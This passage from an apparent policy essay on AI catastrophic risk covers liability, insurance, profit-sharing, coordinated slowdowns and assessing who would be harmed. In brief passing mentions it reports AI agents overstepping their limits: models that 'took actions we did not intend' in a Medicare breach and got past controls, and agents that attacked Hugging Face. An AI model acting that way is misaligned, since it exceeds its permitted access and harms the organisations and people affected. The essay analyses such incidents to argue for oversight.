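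The American government opposes stronger powers for the panel. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that countries should build their own expertise first (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Building expertise first is sensible, but outsiders can't learn much about models whose test results stay private. A modest first power would let the panel send written questions to a developer before a release and publish the answers, somewhat like the impact statement and hearing that New Jersey requires. The American government would keep the final decision.

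### Paying before the harm

An AI developer, like the chemical firm that saved money by dumping its waste, has too little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, so the developer should take it. But if the developer owns only $500 billion, it can lose no more than that in court. Its expected liability is then $500 million, so it saves money by not taking the precaution.

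Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable and have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something much worse. Those damages would reflect the part of the risk that nobody could collect compensation for later. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

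In the example, $9.5 trillion of the loss is uncollectable. If the same flaw is 100 times as likely to cause a small accident as the disaster, courts could add $95 billion to the bill for each small accident. The developer's expected costs would rise to about $10 billion, so it would take the precaution. If small accidents were only ten times as likely, courts would have to add $950 billion to each bill, which the developer doesn't have. The scheme therefore works only for disasters that are usually preceded by many small accidents.

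The Medicare breach is the kind of small accident Weil has in mind. Ordinary damages would cover little more than the cost of investigating and securing an old website. Under his proposal, a court could also use the breach to estimate the chance of an agent getting past the controls on something more dangerous. The court would struggle to do this, because nobody knows how many harmless breaches to expect for each catastrophic one.

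American courts also limit punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, although it has allowed courts to consider harm that could have happened but didn't. An award of $95 billion for a $10 million accident would be 9,500 times the actual damages.

Another objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. If a model helps to find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer might then abandon a model that would have done more good than harm. This is a reason to subsidise the good uses, but a weaker reason to leave victims uncompensated, especially if they are not the people who received the cure.

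Compulsory insurance or a bond would partly solve the problem of collecting compensation, because the money is there before the accident. Insurers would also want to inspect developers and could charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no catastrophe of this kind has happened. No insurer could pay $10 trillion either. The United States handled a similar problem in nuclear power by making reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, victims depend on Congress for compensation. A fund for AI would also have to accept claims from abroad, or people exposed to the risk in poorer countries would need to sue in California.

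Profit sharing addresses the unequal benefits instead. The best-known proposal, the Windfall Clause of 2020, is a voluntary but binding promise by an AI company to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they exceed a substantial fraction of world output, such as 1 percent. A "Distributor" would then find and fund projects that do the most for human welfare (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). One percent of world output is now over $1.1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year.

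The high threshold lets companies sign the promise at little expected cost, but people would bear the risk for years before receiving anything. A lower threshold wouldn't raise much at first. If a company gave its entire profit of $50 billion to the six billion people in poorer countries, each would get about $8. In the earlier example, a person in Lowland would have wanted $10,000 to accept a 1 percent chance of dying. If profits reached $1.1 trillion, giving away half would provide about $92 a person each year, nearly doubling what a Lowlander gains from AI in that example.

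Companies can also revise their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. A law or treaty would be harder to revise, and could give recipients some control over how the Distributor spends the money.

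### Slowing down as source reduction

Source reduction helps most with a risk that nobody can move elsewhere. It can mean building the most dangerous systems more slowly, or making each system safer, like fitting a filter to a factory. Bengio asked the Security Council for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman told the council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. Amodei promised that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)).

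Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators may find reasons to delay a model, but their presence alone doesn't slow anything down. The commitment to source reduction therefore still depends on what each company judges necessary, and a company can't judge that neutrally when it profits from a release.

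The usual objection is that a company or country that slows down will be overtaken. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Suppose two developers each create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and one of them stops. If the other doesn't change, the total risk falls from about 2 percent to 1 percent. But if the other takes over its staff and customers and cuts corners to exploit its lead, its own risk might rise to 2 percent, leaving the total about the same as before the first one stopped.

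This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but it also shows why a joint slowdown would be valuable. A large lead, if the United States has one, leaves more room to slow down without losing it. Companies may need a government's permission to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Countries would need a way to check each other's compliance, which is why Amodei also asked the Council for systems to verify one another's claims. A leader that calls for a slower race may want to protect its lead, so outsiders should judge the terms of the proposal, such as whether they bind the leader as tightly as its competitors.

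The other objection is that people would lose benefits by waiting. As in the earlier example of a year's delay, this is a strong argument only if the delay adds very little safety. Poorer countries may also lose less than this objection suggests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*). Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Dialogue, said developing countries fear that AI is advancing too fast for them ever to catch up (allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*). Slowing the training of new frontier models while spreading the existing ones would give those countries more of AI's benefits, though it would not help a patient who needs a cure that only a more capable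 model could find.

### Assessing who would be hurt

OpenAI said that in the Medicare breach its models "took actions we did not intend". Under an intent test, that statement would answer most complaints of unfairness. An effects test would still require a developer to find out whom its mistakes could hurt and whether it could protect those people better. This assessment could start from two questions Jones asks about global catastrophes: who is more or less affected by a given risk, and who gains or loses from efforts to reduce it.

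No law or company framework seems to require this for catastrophic risk. The main ones measure harm as a total. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Counting deaths treats everyone alike, but a disaster reaches a dollar threshold much sooner in a rich place. It does $1 billion of damage by destroying 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each, or 100,000 homes worth $10,000 each.

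The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires some organisations that use high-risk AI, such as public bodies, to identify the groups the AI is likely to affect. But that duty covers uses such as deciding who gets benefits. Developers of frontier models must instead assess systemic risks "at Union level". A developer could do this without considering anyone outside Europe, much as Mississippi could leave people in Memphis out of its calculations about xAI's turbines.

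An assessment of who would be most at risk in an unprecedented disaster can be useful even though nobody can predict exactly whom it would kill. For an engineered pandemic, a developer could compare how many hospital beds and vaccine factories different regions have. It could also test whether its model's safeguards work as well in Hausa or Bengali as they do in English. These comparisons would cost little relative to training a frontier model.

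They could also reveal unfairness in the precautions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026, it used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. Restrictions meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers can also keep it from defenders. If only selected customers get the full version of a model, a hospital in a poor country will probably be among the last to get it, although that hospital may be the least able to recover from an attack. It would be fairer to give such hospitals early access through a trusted security agency, or to fix their systems for them before the release.

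New York's experience with its fair share rules suggests that if developers only had to write the assessment, they could do so and change nothing. A regulator could prevent this by refusing to approve a release until the developer had adopted any cheap measure that would protect the worst-placed groups. The regulator would need the power to delay a model's release, and the countries whose people are most exposed would have to rely on another country's regulator to use that power.
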